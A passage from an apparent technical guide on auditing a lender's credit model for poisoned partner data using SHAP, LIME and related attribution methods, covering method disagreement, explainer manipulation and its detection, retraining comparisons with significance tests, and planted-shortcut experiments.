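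They also measured fidelity, the share of people for whom the scores still added up to the class the model had predicted. Fidelity was 98% after that merger, so checking it would have given little reason for concern. Fidelity is a lenient check because a score can change greatly without changing the class that the total indicates. Comparing the total with the probability the model predicted is a stricter check. In the age example, the recoded scores add up to 0.5, but the model predicted 0.2 for the 30-year-old.

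The lender should therefore choose the encoding before training, use it for both models, and compute the scores on the exact inputs the models receive. If the software splits the referral code into one column for 0 and another for 1, the lender should add the two columns' Shapley values before judging the code.

### When methods disagree

Two methods can also explain the same model differently on the same data. Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in a 2022 study. They asked data scientists what counts as disagreement and based their measures on the answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each feature to be in the same position, and sign agreement requires its scores to have the same sign. Other measures compare whole rankings.

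Suppose SHAP ranks a loan's features as code, income, debt, and LIME ranks them as income, code, debt. Feature agreement for the top three is 100%, but rank agreement is only one in three, because only debt has the same position in both lists. If only the top feature is compared, agreement is zero. An auditor could therefore call the same two explanations identical or contradictory, depending on which measure they chose.

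Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also surveyed data scientists and found that many used ad hoc rules of thumb to resolve conflicts between explanations. This is risky in an audit because someone who wants to accept the data can pick the method that makes it look harmless.

In a newer study of software that detects attacks in network traffic, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) compared explanations on four datasets. Across 66 pairs of configurations per dataset, the average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The average overlap between top-five lists was between 0.17 and 0.32. If overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features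 on the two lists, two lists that share two of their five features have an overlap of 0.25.

Those averages overstate the disagreement between methods, because many of the pairs also involve different models, which may rely on different features. In one comparison without this problem, El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network on one dataset. The rank correlation was −0.137, so the two rankings were slightly opposed.

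Tests of explanation quality do not always settle which method to believe. El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran each method in its standard form and in a version designed to respect the rules of network traffic, for example by not assigning one protocol's settings to a connection that uses another. They tested the explanations by replacing highly ranked features with average values and checking whether the model's output changed accordingly. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. On the neural networks, integrated gradients scored better than DeepLIFT in the standard versions but worse in the versions designed to respect traffic rules.

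Stability was no better a guide. In six settings, standard LIME chose the same top features on every run. The version with more realistic rows had an average overlap of 0.575 between runs. That version changed both how LIME sampled rows and how it repaired invalid ones, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. But it shows that perfect repeatability can depend on the kind of rows LIME creates.

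Agreement between methods can also be misleading. The rule-respecting versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a rank correlation of 0.971 on one dataset, but much of that could be because both explained the same network and used the same rule to choose a reference point. If that reference point is poor, both methods may produce similarly poor attributions.

Some disagreements between scores are harmless because the methods measure different things. In the earlier model that used only the referral code, the code had a large mean absolute Shapley value, zero permutation importance and a negative SAGE value on the lender's own rows. All three were correct, and an auditor who averaged them would lose the differences between them.

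It makes sense to choose the methods, settings and measure of agreement before seeing any scores, and to write down what each method should detect. If two methods still disagree about a column, the auditor can change that column and see what happens to the predictions.

### What the model uses and what causes the outcome

A high score for income is evidence that the model uses income, not that a higher income would make someone repay. For example, if the lender changed every applicant's referral code from 0 to 1, the code-only model would raise their predicted chance of repayment from 0.3 to 0.7, but the number of loans repaid would stay the same.

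Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for marginal Shapley values concerns only the model's output, so the score does not estimate the input's effect on borrowers. To estimate that effect, the lender would need an experiment or a defensible account of how income, debt and repayment influence one another.

A column can also score highly without being correlated with the outcome. Suppose recorded income is the sum of regular pay and a one-off bonus, and another column lists the bonus. Only regular pay affects repayment, and bonuses are unrelated to regular pay. A sensible model subtracts the bonus from recorded income to recover regular pay, so it relies on the bonus column even though bonuses are uncorrelated with repayment.

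Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the predicted chance of repayment for each extra thousand of regular pay, which is recorded income minus the bonus. On average, borrowers have a recorded income of 50 thousand and a bonus of 10 thousand. An applicant with a recorded income of 70 thousand and a bonus of 20 thousand gets a score of +0.20 for income and −0.10 for the bonus. The total of +0.10 is right, because the applicant's regular pay is 50 thousand and the average is 40 thousand. The bonus scores −0.10 even though it is unrelated to repayment.

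Statisticians call such a column a suppressor, because it helps a model remove irrelevant variation from another column. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance among the methods that give importance to suppressors. It treats this as a defect, since people may conclude that the column is related to the outcome. A medical researcher, for instance, might waste years on a measurement that only corrects for noise in another one.

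One proposed remedy is to call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That rule would suit a search for promising medical measurements, but it would be a poor one for this audit. The referral code has no association with repayment in the lender's records, so the rule would exclude it even if the candidate model used it.

Suppressors also make it harder to judge whether a column belongs in the model. A column with a high score and no correlation with the label could be a planted feature or a useful correction. The lender can find out what the column records, and test whether removing it from training makes predictions on trusted rows better or worse. Removing the bonus column should make them worse.

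### Who should hold the model and the data

All of these checks assume that no one has manipulated the model or the data. Someone who controls the model or the background data can distort LIME and SHAP scores so that a feature the model relies on looks unimportant.

This matters most when an outside auditor examines a company's finished product. Hwang and colleagues describe an audit in which the company prepares the data, and the auditor receives copies and may query the model but not inspect it. The auditor can compute every score correctly and still get a misleading picture. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend that audits also cover the decisions made in preparing the data.

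*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a way to detect one kind of manipulation using only queries to the model. The auditor collects real rows independently of the company. The method checks how well the model's output for each row fits its outputs for similar real rows, then repeats the check for the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP creates. An unusually large gap between the two results is a warning sign of manipulation.

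The tests of the method used data about criminal defendants, German borrowers, and crime in US communities. They included three cases without manipulation and five with it for each explainer.

| Gap measured by the detector | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

The detector could separate every manipulated case from every honest one. Any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 worked for SHAP, but for LIME the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the difference to the less realistic rows that LIME creates, which can make an honest model look inconsistent. With only eight cases per explainer and such a narrow range for LIME, an auditor could not safely use the same threshold on a new dataset.

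The researchers also tried to repair the explanations by discarding suspicious artificial rows before computing the scores. In the data on defendants, this revealed race as an important feature, which the manipulation had hidden. The detector's performance hardly fell when they fitted it on only 10% of the available reference rows.

The experiments used simple rule-based models and one type of manipulation. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that behaves deceptively only some of the time, which may be harder to catch. They acknowledge that collecting realistic reference rows and repeatedly querying a commercial system can be expensive. A clean result from the detector therefore provides weaker evidence than direct control of the model.

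The lender is better placed than that outside auditor because it can train the models itself. It should obtain the partner's raw records, prepare both datasets with its own code, and train the baseline and candidate models on its own systems. It should also choose the background data and reference rows, and record the settings. The partner can then influence the candidate model only through the rows it supplied, which is the influence the lender wants to measure.

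The lender cannot make this comparison if the partner sends only a trained model or a finished table of scores. It would have to trust the partner's account of the data, encoding and training, which the audit is supposed to check. An independent auditor can make the comparison instead, provided the partner doesn't choose the rows or run the calculations.

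## Comparing models trained with and without the candidate data

Testing data by training a model on it is an established defence against poisoning. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a filter that learns from the email its users receive. The researchers added spam messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, which taught the filter to treat those words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter blocked so much legitimate email that it would have been useless to most users.

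Nelson and colleagues' defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how adding each message to a training set affects the filter, and discards messages that do a lot of harm. Each test used only 20 training messages and 50 test messages. They report that the defence greatly reduced the damage from this attack.

The lender could test the partner's loans one by one in the same way, but a single row among thousands has almost no effect on a model. The referral code becomes influential only because thousands of rows show the same pattern. Testing the whole file at once measures their combined effect, and comparing the models' feature scores as well as their accuracy can identify the column responsible for a change.

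### The procedure

1. Set aside reference rows from both files before training anything.
2. Set aside a control set of further trusted rows, equal in number to the candidate rows.
3. Train ten baseline models on the remaining trusted data, each with a different random seed.
4. Train ten candidate models on the same trusted data plus the candidate rows.
5. Train ten control models on the same trusted data plus the control set.
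6. Score all thirty models on the same reference rows, with the same background data and settings.
7. For each feature, compare the candidate models' scores with those of the baseline and control models.

The control is necessary because adding sound data also changes a model. With more rows, a flexible model can learn weaker patterns, so a legitimate column may gain importance just because the training set is bigger. The control models show how large this effect is. A lender that can't spare enough trusted rows could instead replace some trusted rows with candidate rows, so that the baseline and candidate models are trained on the same number of rows.

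The lender should choose settings such as tree depth once, using trusted data, and keep them for every model. If it tuned each group separately, a difference in scores might come from the tuning.

Some training algorithms use no randomness, so changing the seed has no effect. Ten logistic regressions fitted to the same rows will have the same coefficients, so the spread within each group will be zero and even a trivial difference between groups will look large by comparison. In that case, the lender can train each model on a random resample of its rows. Resampling is useful for other algorithms too, because it shows how much the scores depend on which borrowers are in the file.

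### Which rows to score

The reference rows can come from the trusted data, from candidate rows kept out of training, or from both. The table shows whether each method can detect that a model uses the referral code. This code is random in the lender's records and matches the outcome in 95% of the partner's records.

| Method | Trusted rows | Held-out candidate rows | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
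| Mean absolute Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME, with suitable settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change in predictions after a shuffle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permutation importance | No | Yes | Yes, but about half as large |
| SAGE | Yes, as a negative score | Yes, as a positive score | Yes, but the code looks useful |

Permutation importance misses the code on trusted rows because shuffling a column that is already random there doesn't add to the error.

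Scoring the lender's and partner's rows together can hide that a feature worsens predictions on one of the sets. For the earlier model that uses only the referral code, the SAGE value was −0.04 on the lender's rows and +0.14 on the partner's. On an equal mix it was +0.05, which makes the code look helpful. The lender should therefore score the two sets separately.

The main comparison should use trusted rows, because they resemble the lender's own applicants and the partner had no influence over them. The candidate rows allow a second check. If the code has a large Shapley value on both sets of rows but a large permutation importance only on the candidate rows, the model has learned a link that exists only in the partner's file.

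None of these methods can detect a rare trigger that appears in neither the reference rows nor the background data.

### How much scores vary between retrainings

Two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. Suppose the partner's file also has a branch number that always matches the referral code, and a model needs a total weight of 0.4 on that information. The model could put all of that weight on either feature or split it between them in any proportion. Every version makes the same predictions on the partner's rows, but the code's mean absolute Shapley value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Which version the lender gets may depend on the random seed.

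Researchers call the existence of different models that predict about equally well model multiplicity. Fisher and colleagues, whose version of permutation importance works for any model, also proposed "model class reliance", the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all such models of a given type. If the range is wide, a feature's high score in one model doesn't show that other good models need it.

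SHAP scores can change when the auditor retrains the model, and also when the auditor explains the same model again. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared these two sources of variation on four datasets and five types of model. They first varied the training seed and kept the explanation settings fixed. They then kept one trained model and drew five background samples of 100 rows each.

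On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement between explanations than redoing the explanation did. The reverse was true on the two large datasets, with about 45,000 rows each. This is plausible because a small dataset puts fewer constraints on what a model learns.

The experiment did not completely separate the sources of variation. On three of the datasets, KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition of features. On the German Credit dataset, which has 16 features, it sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, and the software's seed did not control this sampling. Even when the explanations used all the training rows as background data, the top three features for two neural networks changed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for most sampling methods.

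The effect on individual explanations was often large. The table shows how often two explanations of the same neural network prediction had different top three features.

| Dataset | Training and test rows | Different top three |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 24% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, even the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. Increasing the background sample from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%.

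An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. The model gave one applicant in the German data a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, but across five explanations of that prediction, the score for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 and its rank from second to eleventh.

The scores usually changed much less than the ranks. When several features have nearly equal scores, a small change can reorder them. An auditor should therefore compare the size of each feature's score before comparing rankings.

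Replacing the background data with a few typical rows, which K-means clustering can produce, makes repeated explanations agree more with each other. But Hwang and colleagues found that, on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features obtained with the clustered background differed from those obtained with the full background data in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

These figures describe single predictions. An audit averages over many reference rows, which should reduce the noise, although an unusual background sample can affect every row at once. Using the same background rows for all thirty models keeps differences between background samples out of the comparison. The lender can repeat the scoring with a second sample to see whether the conclusion holds.

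More retraining usually helps more than repeated scoring. If scores vary between models with standard deviation σ_t, and between explanations of the same model with standard deviation σ_e, the average over n models scored m times each has variance

σ_t²/n + σ_e²/(nm)

This assumes that the two kinds of variation are independent. If σ_t is 0.010 and σ_e is 0.005, scoring ten models once each gives a standard error of 0.0035. Scoring each of them ten times reduces it only to 0.0032, while training ten more models and scoring all twenty once each reduces it to 0.0025.

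Scoring can still take most of the computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions from a model with ten features. If the time is proportional to the number of rows, scoring thirty such models on 1,000 reference rows each would take about 80 hours. Scoring tree models with TreeSHAP would take much less time.

### Testing the differences in the loan example

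Suppose the lender trains ten models of each kind and computes mean absolute Shapley values on its own reference rows. The numbers in this table are invented, and those in brackets are standard deviations across the ten models.

| Feature | Baseline | Control | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.100 (0.015) | 0.099 (0.015) | 0.085 (0.015) |
| Debt | 0.050 (0.008) | 0.051 (0.008) | 0.046 (0.008) |
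| Referral code | 0.004 (0.002) | 0.006 (0.002) | 0.110 (0.010) |

The code's baseline score is slightly above zero because the models fit chance patterns in their training data.

To compare a change with retraining variation, the lender divides it by its standard error, which for two groups of ten models is

√(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations. Between the baseline and candidate models, the code's score rises by 0.106 with a standard error of 0.0032, so the rise is about 33 standard errors. Measured from the control models, it is about 32, so the size of the training set does not explain it.

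Income falls by 0.015 with a standard error of 0.0067, a change of 2.2 standard errors. A t-test gives a p-value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 4% of comparisons. This would be significant at the usual 5% level if the lender had tested only income, but it tested three columns, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With three columns, the threshold becomes 0.017, and the change in income is no longer significant. The code's small rise from 0.004 at baseline to 0.006 in the control also has a p-value of 0.038, so it is not significant after the correction either. Without the correction, the lender might have flagged a problem in its own data.

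Wider tables make the problem worse. In a table with 200 columns where nothing had changed, uncorrected tests would flag ten columns on average. The corrected threshold is 0.00025, which requires a difference of about 4.5 standard errors with ten models in each group. The difference for the referral code would still easily exceed that.

The number of retrainings limits how strong the evidence can be. In a permutation test, the lender pools the two groups' scores and counts how many of the possible splits into two equal groups give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three models in each group there are only 20 splits, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With ten there are 184,756 splits, and the smallest is about 0.00001. A lender testing 200 columns with the Bonferroni correction would need at least eight models in each group.

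With enough retrainings, even a trivial change will pass a significance test, so the lender should also decide beforehand how large a change matters. If it chose 0.02, only the code's change in the table would count. The fall in income's importance is smaller than that and about the size of the normal variation between two retrainings. It could be a side effect of the code, since a model that predicts repayment from the code can rely less on income.

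The finding shows that training on the partner's file made the models rely on the code, but it doesn't prove tampering. For example, staff could have produced the same scores by innocently filling in the column after learning whether each loan had been repaid.

The lender should hold the file back, ask how the partner filled in the column, and count how often each code goes with each outcome. The lender could have found the 95% match from that count, without training any models. Training is more useful when the signal depends on a combination of columns, or when a table has many columns related to the outcome and the lender needs to know which ones the model uses.

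### Comparing whole rankings

Commercial monitoring services often summarise changes in feature scores with one number. The AWS documentation *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a service that uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) to compare a model's feature ranking on its training data with the same model's ranking on the live data it receives after deployment.

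Let f_i be the feature ranked i-th on the training data, f′_i the feature ranked i-th on the live data, and a(f) the score of feature f on the training data. Then

NDCG = [Σ a(f′_i)/log₂(i+1)] / [Σ a(f_i)/log₂(i+1)]

Lower positions count less because the logarithm grows with i. If the order of the features stays the same, NDCG is 1. In the documentation's example, a college admissions model has attribution scores of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank on the training data. On the live data the order is reversed, and NDCG falls to 0.69. The service raises an alert when NDCG is below 0.90.

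To use the formula in the loan audit, the lender would replace the training data with the baseline models and the live data with the candidate models. In the next table, the candidate models' scores for income and debt stay at 0.085 and 0.046, while the score for the code varies.

| Code's score in the candidate models | Order | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | Income, debt, code | 1.00 | No |
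| 0.080 | Income, code, debt | 0.95 | No |
| 0.110 | Code, income, debt | 0.69 | Yes |

The code's baseline score is 0.004, so it can become twenty times as important without causing an alert. NDCG uses only the order of the new scores, not their size, and weights each feature by its old score. This makes it sensitive to features that were already important, but an auditor is often looking for a feature that didn't matter before.

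The AWS service also reports each feature's average SHAP score, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, so users can monitor individual columns. Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but an auditor can easily compute the formula without it. The formula is better suited to summarising a comparison than to deciding whether to accept a file.

### Training a classifier to tell explanations apart

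Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, use the full set of scores instead of a summary. They compute SHAP values for one model on two sets of rows, then train a second model, the detector, to predict which set each explanation came from. They measure the detector's AUC on fresh rows. If it does better than chance, its coefficients show which features' scores differ between the two sets.

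A synthetic test gradually increased the correlation between two inputs without changing the distribution of either one. The detector's AUC rose with the inputs' correlation, and the relationship between them had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for NDCG and 0.97 for a measure that used only the model's predictions.

In another test, they gradually added people from an ethnic group that was missing from the training data. The detector's output had a correlation of 0.98 with the group's share. The correlation for NDCG was 0.37 for a logistic regression and 0.81 for a model made of decision trees. A standard comparison of the input columns reached 0.99, so detecting this change did not require explanations.

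Explanations can show which changes affect the model. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to 2018 data. The explanations for Puerto Rico differed most from those for California, mainly because of the scores for place of birth.

Explanation shift compares two datasets under one model, but the lender needs to compare two models on the same rows. A baseline model that does not use the referral code will give it a score of zero in both the partner's file and the lender's. In one of Mougan and colleagues' tests, shifting a column that the model did not use changed neither the predictions nor the explanations. They also note that a fixed model's explanations don't change when only the link between inputs and labels changes, since the model does not receive the labels. Planting a referral code changes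 that link, so the lender has to train a new model to see its effect.

One experiment compared two models with the same inputs but different labels. The labels were x₁²x₂ plus noise for one model and x₁x₂² plus noise for the other. The two models' inputs, labels and predictions had indistinguishable distributions, but their SHAP values differed. This supports using explanations to compare models, although swapping the roles of two features is a much bigger change than most audits would need to detect.

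An auditor who adapts the method has to account for variation between retrained models. Suppose two baseline models add slightly different amounts for the referral code, so that its Shapley values are ±0.00400 in one and ±0.00405 in the other. A decision tree could separate the two models' explanations perfectly, with an AUC of 1, even though the difference is trivial.

Logistic regression, which Mougan and colleagues used as the detector in most of their experiments, can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the code's scores are ±0.004 in the baseline model and ±0.110 in the candidate model, and half the applicants have each code. If nothing else differs, the logistic regression's AUC will be 0.5, because the large scores lie equally above and below the small ones. Adding the absolute scores as inputs would solve this.

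The lender can reduce the first problem by training the detector on explanations from some of the models and testing it on the others, with different applicants in each step. It should then compare the AUC for telling candidate models from baseline models with the AUC for telling control models from baseline models. A large gap between the two is evidence that the candidate data changed how the models use their inputs. The lender still needs the feature-by-feature comparison to measure how much their use changed.

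### A poisoning study that lacked these checks

In *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) compared models trained on clean and poisoned data. They simulated drones that form teams to observe points of interest, and trained a random forest on data from 10,000 simulated solutions to predict the best team from the drones' positions. They then retrained the forest with false positions and poor team choices, raising the share of poisoned data from 10% to 40%, and compared SHAP scores on 100 test samples.

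They report a significant difference from the clean model at every severity they tested, but their own p-values do not support this.

| Poisoned share | Mann–Whitney U | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1373.0 | 0.2574 |
| 30% | 968.5 | 0.0005 |
| 40% | 982.5 | 0.0007 |

The Mann–Whitney test checks whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. A p-value of 0.2574 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The results are therefore evidence of a change at 30% and 40%, but not at 20%. They also do not support using SHAP to detect poisoning at levels just above 10%, where, according to the study, the effects of poisoning become identifiable.

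It is also unclear what the test compared, because the reported U and p fit groups of about 56 values each, not 100. With 100 values in each group, a U of 1373 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference.

Asadi and colleagues do not report training several models at each poisoning level or training a control on additional clean data, so the differences at 30% and 40% could partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The forest's accuracy fell from 91% to 63%, so a simple accuracy test would have revealed the most severe poisoning. Auditors most need SHAP to detect poisoning that leaves accuracy high, and the study does not show whether it can.

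Asadi and colleagues mention the EU AI Act as a reason to develop such checks. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, to be resilient against attacks. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Article 15 does not name a method, so comparing feature scores is not required and may not be enough to comply.

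## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers test attribution methods by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know which feature the scores should pick out. A method can miss a planted feature that the model uses, or flag one that the model doesn't use. The best-known of these experiments, from 2016 to 2023, used pictures or text instead of tables, so some of their results apply to a loan file better than others.

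### Snow, wolves and artificial words

In the most famous experiment with a planted shortcut, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They trained a logistic regression on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

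The researchers showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine learning course, ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as huskies or wolves. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same ten pictures and answered again.

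| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can help people see an obvious shortcut. However, nearly half the students had already guessed the answer from the two mistakes. All of them saw the explanations on their second look, so some of the improvement could have come from looking twice. The experiment also did not include a classifier that ignored the snow, so it could not show how often people would wrongly blame the snow.

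In a second test from the same paper, which is closer to tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to product reviews. Each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation reviews, but in 10% of both classes in the test reviews. Used alone, such a word predicts the class correctly 55% of the time, a much weaker signal than a referral code that matches the outcome in 95% of rows.

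The researchers trained pairs of random forests until two were almost equally accurate on the validation reviews but at least five percentage points apart on the test reviews. A simulated user then read explanations of a few validation reviews, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, this user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with a method that removes one word at a time. Using SP-LIME to select the reviews to explain improved the user's choices further.

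The presence or absence of a word is like a column of 0s and 1s in a table, so the result is encouraging for tabular data. But the simulated user recognised every artificial word it was shown. The test therefore shows only that LIME's explanations included the planted words. It does not show that a person would have realised they were planted.

### Measuring the contrast between two models

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a test that compares two models, as an audit does. They pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each of ten objects appeared equally often in each of ten scenes, for a total of 100,000 pictures. They trained one model to name the object and another to name the scene.

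Removing the objects cut the first model's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance. The second model's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore show that the first model relies on the objects and the second does not.

Yang and Kim measure it with the model contrast score. They scale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, average the attribution inside the object's outline for each model, and subtract the scene model's average from the object model's. If a method gives a dog 0.6 in the object model and 0.2 in the scene model, the contrast score is 0.4. If it gives the dog 0.6 in both, the score is zero, even though its heatmap for the object model looks convincing.

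A second series of models is closer to the lender's problem because they all had the same task. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers. For the first, they pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and no other scene, so the dog identified the scene. For each later model they added dogs to one more kind of scene, until dogs appeared in every scene and no longer helped to tell them apart. Removing the dog from the bamboo forest pictures lowered the first model's accuracy on them from 97% to 78%, but the last model's only from 95% to 93%.

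GradCAM and TCAV followed this decline closely. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. The results of the other methods changed much less from model to model. Guided backpropagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels, highlighted the dog's edges every time.

To test for false alarms, Yang and Kim added a clearly visible dog to each picture and adjusted its pixels until it had almost no effect on the model's output. Most of the methods still gave the dog's area noticeably more credit in over 80% of the pictures. The exceptions were GradCAM and the plain gradient, which scores a pixel by how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly.

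The plain gradient nevertheless had a low contrast score, so a method can avoid false alarms on one model and still be poor at showing how two models differ. The experiment did not include LIME or SHAP, but an auditor can compute the same contrast for any method that scores each feature.

### Random labels that force a model to use the plant

Planting a feature does not guarantee that a model will use it, since the original features may predict the label well enough. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dealt with this by making the original features useless. They collected photographs of bird species that are hard to tell apart, paired the species, and gave every picture a random label. They then altered only the pictures labelled positive, in one of five ways:

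- blurring the outer part of the picture
- darkening the centre
- shifting the colours in a stripe
- replacing some pixels in a stripe with random ones
- adding a watermark

After this, the bird carries no information about the label. A model that ignores the alteration is right half the time on average, and with 200 test pictures it has less than a 1 in 10^43 chance of reaching 95% by luck. Any model that reaches 95% must be using the region where the alteration can appear.

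Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models, of which 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. For each of these, they calculated the share of the total attribution that fell inside the region:

share = (sum of |score| over pixels in the region) / (sum of |score| over all pixels)

A correct method should give nearly 100%. Random scores would give about the region's share of the picture, so a region covering 40% of it would get about 40%.

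None of the five methods consistently put close to 100% of the credit inside the region. The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture), GradCAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the picture. The average pixel inside the region therefore got 3.3 times as much credit as one outside it, but 31% of the credit went to pixels that could not have helped.

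That 31% may look worse than it is because the share adds up absolute values, so faint noise spread over thousands of pixels counts as much as one bright patch in the wrong place. The same can happen in a wide table. If the referral code scores 0.40 and 199 useless columns score 0.002 each, the code's share is only 50%, although its score is 200 times that of any other column. An auditor should look at the size of each column's score as well as its share.

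Zhou and colleagues also scored their models at several stages of training. As a model became more accurate, it must have relied more on the alteration, so the share of attribution on the alteration should have risen. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy, which suggests that such heatmaps are unreliable for comparing models that rely on a feature to different degrees.

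They also made each alteration at five strengths. The watermark lettering, for example, ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP attributions to the watermark were higher when it was more visible, so SHAP was least helpful with the faint marks that people are most likely to overlook. For the other combinations of method and alteration, attributions had no consistent relationship with visibility.

The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. The models used both presence and absence, because a missing watermark meant a negative label. LIME can hide a watermark by greying out a patch, but it cannot easily add one to an image that lacks it. This problem is less likely with tables, because replacing an applicant's code of 0 with background values introduces some 1s, so the 0 can get its own score.

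### When the planted feature has competition

In a real file, the legitimate features also predict the label. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. At r = 0.5 the labels are random, and at r = 1 they are all correct.

The Shapley formula gives a rough idea of what to expect if we treat the bird and the alteration as two players and accuracy as the earnings. Suppose r is 0.8 and the model is always right. Its accuracy is 50% with neither player, 100% with the alteration alone, and at most 80% with the bird alone.

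| Order | Alteration adds | Bird adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration first | 50 points | 0 points |
| Bird first | at least 20 points | at most 30 points |
| Average | at least 35 points | at most 15 points |

The alteration should therefore get at least 70% of the credit. For any r, the minimum is 1.5 − r.

Across 120 models, SHAP's credit for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. Its credit for the other alterations showed no such pattern, and most other methods also fell outside the predicted range. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning. But the comparison is not entirely fair to SHAP, because the calculation divides up accuracy, as SAGE does, while SHAP divides up the model's output.

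Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. A network trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate. They then examined its attention weights, which it uses to combine the words of a text and which some researchers read as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, close to the share they would get if attention were spread evenly over all words.

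In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. The first network put its attention on exactly those words. Across that network and ten more, the share of attention on those words averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so the first result alone would have been misleading.

### Checking that the model uses what was planted

Random labels prove that a model uses something in the altered region, but not that it uses everything there. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects both at the edge and in the centre. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that gave the central objects no credit would therefore have been right, but a researcher who assumed that the network used every planted object would have marked it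 wrong.

The bird experiment avoids this problem by measuring the share of credit inside the region, where the credit should fall whichever part of the region the model uses. The problem remains in tests that compare a heatmap with the whole planted pattern.

*AttributionLab* set a network's weights by hand so that it was known exactly which pixels mattered. The network counted the pixels of certain colours in a picture and named the most common of those colours. The paper graded each attribution method with an F1 score, which is high only if the method credits most of the relevant pixels and few others, and set the pass mark at 0.5.

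DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the test ignored the sign of each pixel's score and failed when the test counted it. It found the right pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. These errors may do less harm in an audit that uses mean absolute scores than in an explanation of one person's loan decision.

LIME's result depended on the software that divided the picture into patches. It failed with one program and passed with two others, only one of which would have passed at a stricter pass mark of 0.6. Integrated gradients, which compares a picture with a reference colour, failed when that colour was black but passed when it was the true background, a very dark grey. Such a small change can decide the result, which gives the lender another reason to repeat its scoring with a second background sample.

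### When nobody knows what to look for

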